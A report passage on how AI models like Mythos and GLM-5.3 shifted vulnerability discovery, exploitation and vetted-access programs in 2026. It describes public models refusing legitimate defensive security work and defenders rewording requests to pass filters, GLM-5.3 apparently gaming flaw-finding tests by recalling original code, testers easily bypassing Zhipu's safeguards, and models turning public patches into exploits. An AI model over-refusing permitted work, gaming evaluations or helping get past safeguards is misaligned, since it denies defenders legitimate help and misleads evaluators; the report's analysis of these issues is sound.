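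Mosk also has no data on whether users installed the fixes, so the study does not show how many people the repairs protected.

### Where the outside researchers went

From April, outsiders who searched the Glasswing firms' code for rewards competed with in-house teams that had a much stronger model. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams outside the Glasswing firms who had been credited for at least one flaw published in 2024.

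After the launch, researchers whose 2024 finds were all in the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in that code, relative to researchers with no finds in it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. Their chance of reporting something in a given month did not change, so they seem to have switched to other vendors' code rather than quit.

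If so, Mythos created a positive security externality. A burglar who sees a lock may move on to a neighbor's house, but a researcher who no longer finds flaws in Microsoft's code may turn to a smaller vendor that never had Mythos and report flaws there. That vendor's customers then become safer without having done anything.

The effect was small, though. Mosk calculates that researchers who had done more than half of their 2024 work on Glasswing code each reported about one fewer flaw in that code every two years. Together, the 981 researchers reported about 40 fewer a month, while total disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by more than 1,000 a month. These researchers had previously found a flaw in other vendors' code only about once every four years, so even two and a half times that rate is less than one a year.

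It is also unclear how much of the shift Mythos caused. Mosk grouped the researchers by where they had found flaws in 2024, and people chosen for a good year in one place tend to do less well there later, even if nothing else changes. The monthly figures show this kind of drift during 2025, well before Mythos launched. Mosk acknowledges that part of the 57 percent decline would probably have happened anyway.

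The number of flaws in Glasswing code found only by people with no credits in 2024 quadrupled after the launch, which also fits poorly with the idea that in-house AI drove outsiders away. If the firms' own searches had left little to find, newcomers should have struggled too. They may have had better tools or more time than the established researchers, or the publicity around Mythos may have drawn them in, but the records do not show which. Other vendors may still have gained from the researchers who moved, but Mosk's data do not show that Mythos caused them to move.

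### Why a smaller share does not mean fewer attacks

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. But the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch, so the lower share does not by itself show a large gain in safety.

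The share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that attackers were not using. Some invented round numbers show how this dilution works:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | 400 | 1,200 |
| Flaws that attackers exploit | 6 | 6 |
| Share exploited | 1.5% | 0.5% |

The share falls by two thirds, but attackers have just as many flaws to use against the same people.

Dilution affects zero-days even more. Mosk uses the word for flaws that attackers were already exploiting when the vendor disclosed them, and their share fell by about 70 percent relative to the Chinese firms. Vendors often learn of such a flaw because somebody has noticed an attack, but a flaw that a model finds by reading the code was, almost by definition, not discovered that way. Adding hundreds of flaws found by models to the total reduces the share of zero-days even if attackers have as many zero-days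 as before.

Chinese firms are also a poor comparison for exploitation. Many of their exploited flaws are in routers and cameras, and the first public evidence of an attack typically appears 175 days after disclosure, compared with the day of disclosure for the Glasswing firms. In the period Mosk used, attackers exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months. The 26 large non-Chinese firms are a better match. Relative to them, the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws exploited within three months again fell by about two thirds. The change in the share exploited within one month was too uncertain to interpret. Mosk describes the decline as suggestive rather than established.

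The count held steady, but the numbers are too small to prove that attacks stayed the same. Mosk's margin of error for flaws exploited within three months runs from a fall of 68 percent to a rise of 38 percent. For flaws exploited within one month, it includes a doubling.

The steady count is still mildly reassuring in one respect, because Rescorla's argument implies that a surge in disclosures could have led to a surge in attacks, and Mosk found no sign of one. The new flaws looked as dangerous as the old ones on a standard score that predicts exploitation, and the number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Attackers apparently had more material than they could use, and Mosk suggests that they have limited capacity and pick the most profitable flaws.

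That capacity could grow. Mosk's count covers flaws disclosed up to May 2026. By November, Google had reported that attackers had a system that turned patches into working attacks without human help.

A narrower count also suggests that attackers have made little use of the new flaws so far. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) lists 442 published flaws attributable to Anthropic and reports evidence that attackers have exploited two of them. At the 1.3 percent rate Garrity found for AI-assisted discoveries overall, attackers would have exploited about six. But these exploitation counts are small, and attackers have had little time to use the most recent flaws.

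If Project Glasswing helps defenders repair flaws that attackers would otherwise have found and used, it should reduce attacks, and the number of zero-days should fall. So far, the number has not fallen. It may be too early to tell, because most of the zero-days used in the summer of 2026 were probably developed before the project launched. The Glasswing firms also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would take a long time to detect.

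### A head start is not broad access

The attackers in Mosk's study did not have Mythos. In the 100-flaw example from Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the number of zero-days fell by half when only the defender tripled its effort, but rose by half when both sides did. Project Glasswing was an attempt to bring about the first outcome, and Mosk's results provide little evidence about the second. Mosk also expects the race to depend on the two sides' relative capabilities once attackers have comparable models.

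The study therefore provides evidence about only the benefit side of the net effect, namely how much vetted defenders can find and repair. It can't measure the harm that attackers would do with the same model, because Anthropic chose the participants to keep that harm low.

The participants were also far from typical defenders. Anthropic picked companies that write some of the world's most widely used software, and most of them have large security teams and the money to act on what they find. Choosing them made sense because their repairs can reach billions of people. But a manufacturer with one overworked technician would probably not have used the same model to make dozens of extra repairs a month.

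In Mosk's data, the closest thing to broad access is the work of individuals with no stated employer. They had no models beyond those anyone could buy, and the number of flaws they found in the Glasswing firms' code tripled. Attackers could buy the same models, but the records include the flaws attackers found only if somebody noticed the attack.

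## What has happened since similar models became available to everyone?

Anthropic expected the defenders in Project Glasswing to have a lead of 6 to 12 months, but they may have had less than five. On August 14, 2026, the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, announced the open-weight model GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company thought the model so capable of finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. After that, anyone could download the weights.

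Whether the lead ended at that point depends on how close GLM-5.3 comes to Claude Mythos Preview, and the estimates differ.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers estimate the lag by testing an open-weight model, finding the earlier closed model that did about as well, and counting the months between the two releases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, did this in July 2026 for GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave the model 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws and breaking codes, with five attempts at each. It also tested the model on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

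The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, also tested GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3 comes from *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, in which Barry combines results from several tests into one index.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Closed models at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
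| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. AISI gives the network result less weight than the results on short tasks because it has only a few networks to test on. Nobody was defending those networks either, so the test shows how far a model gets unopposed.

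Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. One attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. For the price of 100 attempts with Claude, an attacker or defender could make about 185 with GLM-5.2 or 7,100 with DeepSeek. The extra attempts may not help much, since DeepSeek's model made less progress than a Claude model that already trailed the best models when it was released.

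Counting Epoch AI's lag back from August suggests that GLM-5.3 was about as good as the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This lag in hacking ability is also longer than the lag in overall capability, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts at an average of four months since January 2026. AISI had warned that its own figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would soon repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and GLM-5.3 apparently had not done so on Epoch AI's index.

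Anthropic disagrees. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived." They cite GLM-5.3's ability to build complete exploits without human help, the same ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. They also quote CAISI's September assessment, which ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic's testers easily got around the safeguards Zhipu had put on the model. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though it can also help defenders. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and its decision to restrict Mythos Preview looks wiser if GLM-5.3 is dangerous.

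The two views are compatible because a model can build a working exploit and still fail at harder targets that Mythos Preview could handle. The AI security company Irregular found something like this when it ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model.

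Irregular also found a reason to distrust some test scores. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. Comparing the code with the original can reveal a planted flaw, but not a real one that was there all along. Closed models also do this, so the problem affects comparisons between models less than it affects claims about how well any of them can find real flaws.

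Zhipu has also found real vulnerabilities. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) gives the company's count of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old. Zhipu rated 1,097 of them as medium to high severity. The count does not include how many the maintainers have fixed. In Anthropic's much larger effort, far fewer vulnerabilities were fixed than found.

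### Turning a published fix into an attack

A model can help an attacker without finding new vulnerabilities, because defenders publish their fixes. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox, a browser developed in public, during the patch gap (the time between a fix becoming public and users installing it). The setup, described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), was meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. The model had up to 48 hours for each of six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, and could use only information that was public when that version came out.

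GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six. Each time, it produced a web page that could take a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor doing anything except opening the page. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic test environment.

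An attacker starting from nothing might face something like the larger of the two sums, which comes to more than $16,000 for each of the six versions. A group that already has a working setup, or can copy one, pays about $1,000 for the next version. The experiment therefore suggests that these attacks are better suited to a criminal business that plans to repeat them than to a curious amateur.

The researchers also spent about $100,000 on similar attempts against Google Chrome, which failed. They don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. But it does show that a result for one program may not hold for another, even when both do the same job.

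Epoch AI's experiment with GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, also helped to protect Firefox's 200 million users. The attacks on the most recent versions depended on a second flaw, which nobody had published. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, and Mozilla fixed it in the version released on October 27, which should make later attacks of this kind harder.

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. For example, if a fix becomes visible just after one release and reaches users with the next, an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit can use it for 26 days when releases are four weeks apart, but for only five days when they are weekly. Weekly updates cut the attacker's time by about four fifths in this example, but an attacker who needs only 12 hours still has six and a half days, and users who postpone the update stay exposed for longer.

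Ament and colleagues also recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. That suits a project with a large paid staff, but curl, which is short of people, makes fixes for its less serious flaws public before they ship. Secrecy also doesn't help much if models can work out a fix from the finished program, as Anthropic has shown Mythos can do with Windows.

The researchers say they make no claim about how open-weight models will affect the overall balance between attack and defense. Their test had no real victims, and an attacker would still have to lure people to the page and make money from what it stole. Google's November report of an automated system that turned patches into attacks suggests some criminals consider the general approach worthwhile.

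### The PHP flaws of October 2026

So many critical flaws in widely used software became public in October that people began calling the month "Black October." The best known was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Together they let an attacker run code on a web server without an account. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists as affected every PHP version from 5.4.0, released in 2012, to the latest.

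The security firm Wiz found the PHP vulnerability in August with the help of AI models. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that PHP's small team of maintainers had known about it since 2024. The team was too small to fix it promptly, and even after AI made the flaw urgent, the fix took 58 days from Wiz's report.

News of the PHP2Shell vulnerability leaked before the fixes were ready. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to October 17. OffSeq, a security company that runs decoy servers to attract attackers, saw its first suspicious request on October 20, about 16 hours before the PHP team released emergency fixes. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes the worldwide rush to install them. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access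 to their sites as a precaution, so some people could not use services that had not been attacked.

The number of attacks that followed depends on whether attempts count. Arghire reports mass activity soon after the patches came out, while SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found on October 26 that attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys but found no wave of successful attacks. Both can be right, because most of the activity consisted of attempts. OffSeq's figures show that a few people can produce a lot of this activity. In the first 48 hours, its decoys received suspicious requests from only nine internet addresses, one of which sent 269. OffSeq's decoys couldn't be broken into, so its data don't show how often an attack would have worked.

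There were real victims too. In late October, The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) described a suspected China-linked attacker who took full control of 25 servers with an AI-assisted exploit, then targeted the system that manages user accounts in a US government environment. Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) describes what appears to be the same campaign but counts 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries. Although the attack is serious for its victims, they account for a tiny share of the servers that run PHP. But spies try to stay hidden, so a victim may take months to notice them.

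On November 23, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another PHP flaw had reopened the same attack path after the October fixes. On December 3, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

A low number of break-ins could mean that the rush to patch prevented a disaster, or that the flaws were harder to exploit than people feared. Servers running old versions of PHP could help show which explanation is right. OffSeq lists fixes for PHP 7.4 and later but none for versions 5.4 to 7.3, and many servers run outdated versions. If patching explains most of the low number, attackers should have broken into many of those servers. If they broke into only a few, the flaws were probably less useful to attackers than their severity ratings suggested.

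It is even harder to say how much AI added to the harm. Without capable models, the flaw might still be in PHP, known to a few maintainers and perhaps a few spies. Once several groups had such models, somebody was likely to find it soon, so a quick report from Wiz was better than silence. The group suspected of the break-ins used AI, but skilled state hackers might have managed without it, particularly after the leak. AI most clearly worsened the shortage of time, since maintainers had to assume that anyone who heard about the flaws could immediately get a model to work on an exploit.

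### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

A few weeks before the PHP leak, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He expected more security incidents, but as "an acceleration" of existing trouble rather than a new level of risk. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same capability threshold and little seemed to have changed more than a month after anyone could download it. He thought events were refuting the people who had predicted a disaster from such models.

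By October, Lambert was less sure of the argument. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by it but admits to being nervous about it and to not being an expert on computer security. Lambert expects an expensive and laborious change in how the whole industry handles software, and now doubts that "fine" is the right word for it. Lambert also thinks the earlier essay should have given more credit to people who foresaw a period of instability without predicting a catastrophe. Lambert still considers some warnings exaggerated, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's remark in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster."

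Part of the disagreement is about words. Lambert distinguishes between technology companies having to work extra hard to keep people secure and public infrastructure failing. October brought plenty of extra work for the companies but, by the end of the month, little sign of infrastructure failing. Lambert also reads reports of exhausted incident responders as a sign that the system is working. It may be, but the new capabilities still burden responders with overtime, even if every attack fails.

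Lambert's reassessment doesn't resolve a weakness in the comparison with April. GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months, so a quiet September doesn't show what would have happened if attackers had had Mythos on the first day. If Epoch AI's index is right, GLM-5.3 is also weaker than Mythos Preview. And one month is a short time to judge by, since attackers need time to adopt a tool and victims need time to discover a break-in.

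However, the head start may have changed less than its supporters hoped. By early November, maintainers had patched only 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported from its scans of open-source projects, so most were presumably still unpatched when GLM-5.3 came out. If criminals could easily find these flaws with GLM-5.3 and profit from them, one might have expected a larger wave of attacks by now. This supports Lambert's view that finding a flaw is only one of several steps in an attack, and that the other steps still hold attackers back.

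### Looking for the harm in the totals

To tell whether people are safer overall, researchers have to add up attacks and losses over time, because individual cases can't show this. Schneier (2025), in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, describes a framework that Jason Healey and Tarang Jain developed to do so. They sort the available statistics into threat (what attackers do), vulnerability (how exposed their targets are) and consequence (how much damage results). They focus more on trends than on exact levels, and they start from figures that organizations such as Verizon, Mandiant and the FBI already publish.

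In July 2025, Healey and Jain found substantial improvements in measures of threat and vulnerability, but none yet in measures of consequence. Schneier attributes this to better defenses, which had driven out the weaker attackers and left "perhaps fewer but fiercer predators." The result is a warning for 2026 because it shows that measures of threat and vulnerability can improve for years without a reduction in people's losses.

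| Heading | Figure for 2026 | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August, up from an average of 8 a month in 2025 | Google may have become better at noticing them |
| Vulnerability | 2.3 times as many published vulnerabilities in January to October as a year earlier | More people were searching, so more old flaws came to light |
| Vulnerability | Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI in the first half of the year | Nobody may have noticed some attacks, and others may come later |
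| Consequence | The FBI's total of reported losses for 2026 is due in spring 2027 | Reported losses leave out victims who tell no one |

Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, so the model can't explain Google's high count for that month. The reassuring figures don't measure the model's effect either, because they also predate its release. The 14 exploited flaws come from the first half of the year, and Mosk's finding that the number of exploited flaws held steady covers flaws disclosed up to May. Few attackers could have had a model as strong as GLM-5.3 in either period.

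Any count of attacks also mixes three things together:

**recorded attacks = actual attacks × share that somebody notices × share that somebody reports**

Suppose there are 1,000 break-ins a year, and victims notice half of them and report 40 percent of those they notice. The record then contains 200 break-ins. If AI tools raise the share that victims notice to 60 percent the next year, and a new law raises the share they report to 60 percent, the record contains 360. Recorded break-ins have risen by 80 percent, although the actual number is the same. The record can also shrink while break-ins increase, if AI helps attackers hide.

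Another popular measure is the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation, but it is biased toward alarming results for recent flaws. If attackers exploit ten flaws every year, five of them 10 days after disclosure and five after 200 days, an analyst studying an old year sees all ten, and the average is 105 days. For flaws disclosed in October 2026, an analyst working in December can see only the five fast cases, and the average is 10 days. Attackers seem to have become about ten times as fast, although their behavior hasn't changed. A fairer method is to count how many flaws attackers exploit within, say, 30 days of disclosure in both years. A count also avoids the dilution that lowered the Glasswing firms' percentages.

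Losses are closer to what people care about, but figures on them can also mislead. Ransomware gangs, who lock up a victim's files or threaten to publish them, often post the names of victims who refuse to pay, so a longer list can mean more attacks or more refusals. Total ransom payments can fall because victims have better backups, even though the attacks still shut down hospitals and factories. Insurers' figures cover only organizations that bought insurance, which leaves out many of the small firms that cheaper attacks would reach first. Large claims can also take a long time to settle.

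A single event can also dominate a year's total. At the end of October 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance stopped withdrawals while hackers were suspected of stealing billions of dollars. Lambert points out that cryptocurrency companies have a long history of such thefts, so they are a poor guide to whether AI is harming society in new ways. Including the suspected theft might make losses appear to have soared in 2026, even if the total would otherwise show no change.

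A better test of the effects of broad access would track the same measures before and after August 2026. A network of decoy servers kept the same from year to year would show whether attempted attacks are increasing, regardless of improvements in detection elsewhere. Shutdowns of hospitals or city services are hard to hide, so counts of them depend less on how well victims detect attacks and how much they report. For the next stage of their project, Healey and Jain want security companies to publish such figures regularly under the three headings. Even then, the effect of GLM-5.3 would be hard to isolate because it was one of many changes that autumn. Closed models were also improving, and after October far more people were searching for flaws and watching for attacks.

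## Would access for vetted defenders capture most of the benefit?

Through Project Glasswing, a few dozen organizations received a strong model and published far more flaws than they otherwise would have. If vetted defenders produce most of the protection, giving the model to everyone else adds misuse and little further protection. By October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had programs based on this idea that security professionals could apply to join.

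### What vetting unlocks

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and divided it into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in August. The public uses OpenAI's models with standard safeguards: automatic filters screen requests about hacking, and the models themselves refuse some requests. Daybreak Blue loosens these restrictions on several general models so approved users can analyze malware, respond to break-ins and check patches. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, which also write exploits and help with penetration testing.

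Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI says they need a paid plan, proof of identity and a physical security key, and that meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval. Red is open only to organizations, and they need further approval to use the newest security model, which OpenAI introduced on November 5 in *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

The two tiers differ greatly on risky requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test using requests such as bypassing logins and chaining exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber, on Red, completed 95.0 percent of them. The general model it is based on, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 2.0 percent on Blue and 1.5 percent with standard safeguards. One request was for a program that gets around a Mac's password protection and decrypts the browser's cookies, and a thief could use the same program. The test shows how much OpenAI withholds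 from Blue users on risky requests, but not how much Blue helps with everyday defense.

Blue users are also subject to the standard safeguards on the newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, so an independent researcher who passes every check may still have to choose between the best model and one that refuses fewer requests.

On October 6, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with a second program, which it had run alongside Glasswing for about six months and which relaxed the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, and the company's help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, gives the rules:

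| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations, which Anthropic reviews together with the US government |
| Work it allows | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorized attacks on networks, writing exploits | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Users per organization | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
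| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All three tiers include Mythos models, so a single open-source maintainer can now apply for the kind of model that only about 50 organizations could use in April. Applicants have to prove who they are, and the higher tiers have more requirements. A small testing firm without official accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic monitors what members do, and it forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities in every tier.

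Few figures on participation are available. Project Glasswing had grown to about 200 organizations by June, according to CyberScoop. *Scaling Verified AI Access for Cyber Defenders*, a summary of OpenAI's plans, describes a program that was expanding in the spring to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Mosk's study followed about 7,200 established outside researchers and teams, so a program with thousands of members could reach a good share of them.

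Vetting can also be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a website about security tools, reports that its researcher hit a block on Claude one morning and had vetted access that afternoon. That was in the program's early weeks, but Anthropic now attributes delays in its Red Team reviews to high demand.

### Sharing the results but not the model

Defenders don't always need to use the model themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because it lets a criminal try to steer the model toward an attack. Someone who receives only a finished patch or an alert can do much less harm. Since August, business customers have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 through the Claude Security tool, which gives them a list of flaws with suggested fixes but doesn't let them ask Mythos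 for an exploit.

OpenAI relies on security companies for the same purpose. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner program in which firms such as Accenture, Cisco and Cloudflare use the models on behalf of customers, who don't get access themselves. A hospital that lacks the expertise to use an exploit-writing model can still benefit if its security supplier has one.

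These arrangements weaken the case for broad access considerably, because the protection can spread widely while few people control the model. However, the customer must be able to pay for the service, and the supplier must know whose code it is scanning, since a list of flaws in someone else's software is useful to an attacker even without exploits.

### A head start has to produce repairs

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue in *Beyond Glasswing* that vetting gives defenders time to repair their systems before a dangerous capability spreads to attackers. Some researchers call the period between the capability's first demonstration and its spread an adaptation buffer. In May 2025, Ee and Kraprayoon had proposed small coalitions of AI developers and key software makers, much like the one Anthropic formed a year later. They accept that restricting a model delays useful applications and makes it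 harder for outsiders to check the developer's claims about it.

Their main argument is that companies and governments can easily waste the time they gain. They compare this to China's experience with Covid-19. Strict controls held the virus back for two years, but too few vulnerable old people got vaccinated in that time, and many died once the controls ended.

By a rough estimate, a six-month head start would produce fewer than 600 patches if maintainers kept working at the rate they have patched the flaws Anthropic found in open-source projects. Doubling the number of patches maintainers can handle in that time would achieve as much as doubling the head start, and would probably be easier, because no single company controls when a rival releases its weights.

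Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which defenders need help first. They suggest starting with suppliers that protect many customers, and with services such as water and electricity whose failure would do the most damage. Someone then has to turn a general model into a tool that works in a hospital or a port, and test it on a copy of the real system before anyone relies on it. Ee and Kraprayoon cite a US government program that is spending more than $40 million on this kind of work for hospitals. They also propose sending engineers to organizations that can't afford to hire their own.

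Most of the money on offer so far pays for computing. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. Anthropic's direct donations to open-source security organizations through Project Glasswing came to only $4 million. Credits pay for finding flaws and drafting patches, but a volunteer can't use them to hire someone to review the results. VulnCheck reports that Anthropic's public ledger added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes between September and early November. The ledger misses some repairs, but hardly enough to close that gap.

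Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Project Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough. It started sending engineers to operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks, and it offers open-source projects free scans. Sending engineers is close to what Ee and Kraprayoon asked for, but the scans mostly add to the number of vulnerability reports.

### Who gets left out

Any list of approved defenders leaves some people off. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that smaller organizations tend to lose when a company or a government decides who gets the best tools. Large firms can afford lawyers and lobbyists, and Anthropic and OpenAI both gave early access mainly to well-known companies, many of which got it from both. O’Shei (2026) adds in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that the open-source projects those companies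 depend on don't have corporate security budgets. The maintainers of these projects receive reports from other people's tools.

Maintainers and independent researchers have been able to apply for Anthropic's Defense tier since October, so the formal barrier is lower than when R Street wrote, but practical barriers remain. A volunteer who maintains a small software library has to hear about the program, submit identity documents, buy a paid plan and then find time to deal with the results. Many won't do this until something goes wrong, and the library's users can't apply on the volunteer's behalf.

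Foreign companies can't always qualify for access, however hard they try. Ee and Kraprayoon note that the first Glasswing members were mostly large American firms, although much of the world's digital infrastructure is elsewhere. Anthropic later added organizations in other countries. But according to an early October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, it also considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could force the applicant to share its access. It is more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police.

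An honest company can fail this test because of where it operates. Anthropic's separate ban on Chinese-owned companies may prevent misuse, but it also leaves flaws unfixed in Chinese-made routers used in European and American homes.

### When public models refuse defensive work

Defenders outside the programs have to use public models, and Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards on its own "block most cyber work." But anyone can still use Claude to review code, look for vulnerabilities in their own programs, patch known flaws and sort through security alerts. The safeguards are more likely to interrupt someone analyzing malware or checking whether a flaw is exploitable.

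But a maintainer who receives a report of a suspected flaw often needs an exploit to find out whether it is dangerous. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian website SecurityLab that draws on TechCrunch reporting, quotes Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security firm NCC Group, making this point. The flaw may be unreachable in practice or depend on an unusual setup. Without a test, the maintainer might rush out an unnecessary patch or delay an urgent one.

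An employee of a company that makes smartphone components told TechCrunch that the model stops working as soon as it detects a security task. People inside the vetted programs also complain that the same request might get a detailed answer one day and a refusal the next, so they spend time rewording requests instead of studying code. Anthropic warns approved users that they may still run into blocks on permitted work.

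Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) also found in August that the leading models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. None of this shows how much the refusals reduced protection. The people Antipov quotes work mostly on finding flaws and testing defenses by attacking them, which is where filters interfere most. Some of their colleagues don't mind the filters, because they look for flaws themselves and use AI only to understand unfamiliar code.

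A refusal would probably do the most damage during a break-in, but these complaints don't include such a case. A small company might find ransomware on its servers on a Saturday and ask Claude to analyze it. The filters may interrupt, and Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days, but the attackers may have finished by then. A company that had applied earlier, or that could call a security firm with access, wouldn't have this problem.

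Some defenders respond to restrictions by moving to open-weight models. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, thinks the restrictions push law-abiding researchers toward Chinese models such as GLM. Researchers who switch lose some capability, and the developer of the restricted model can no longer monitor them. But some researchers prefer to run a model on their own computers whatever the filters allow, because a flaw nobody else knows about can be worth a great deal of money.

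### How long can the limits hold?

Attackers can switch models as well. The National Academies consider several ways to slow the spread of offensive capabilities, including restricting access to advanced models, limiting their distribution and controlling exports of AI hardware. They conclude that such measures may delay the spread but are unlikely to work for long, because the technology spreads so fast around the world. This is an expert judgment rather than a measurement, and their publication makes no formal recommendations. GLM-5.3 came out within months of Mythos Preview, which is consistent with their conclusion, though it is probably not as capable.

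R Street went further in June and argued that attackers already had what they needed. It cited a test in which the security company AISLE gave eight models code containing a famous flaw that Mythos had found. All eight recognized it, including a tiny model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. But AISLE had chosen the relevant code for them, so they didn't have to do the long search through an operating system that made Mythos's find impressive. R Street's argument was therefore weaker in June than it suggested, though it became stronger when GLM-5.3 came out in August.

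R Street concludes that the market should decide who gets access. Its example is a bank whose security team has the same model as an attacker. The bank can search its private source code directly, while the attacker has to work from outside. This is an advantage for private code that an organization can repair quickly, but not for open-source code, which both sides can read.

Saxe thinks defenders have more to gain from AI than attackers. He wants AI companies to offer their best security capabilities widely through closed models, watch for abuse and respond to it quickly. He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, and warns that otherwise much of the democratic world may end up running Chinese models that execute commands on its servers. He accepts that attackers would gain from such releases but considers this the smaller risk.

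Someone could accept the first recommendation and reject the second. A developer can restrict a closed model later if misuse turns out worse than expected, but can't recall published weights. Saxe's argument about Chinese models is about who controls the software that companies depend on, and it could be right even if stronger open models made cyberattacks worse.

### Nineteen days without Anthropic's best models

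On June 12, 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. They became available again on July 1. R Street points out that the order was meant to keep the models from malicious users but in practice shut out everyone, including defenders in the United States and allied countries.

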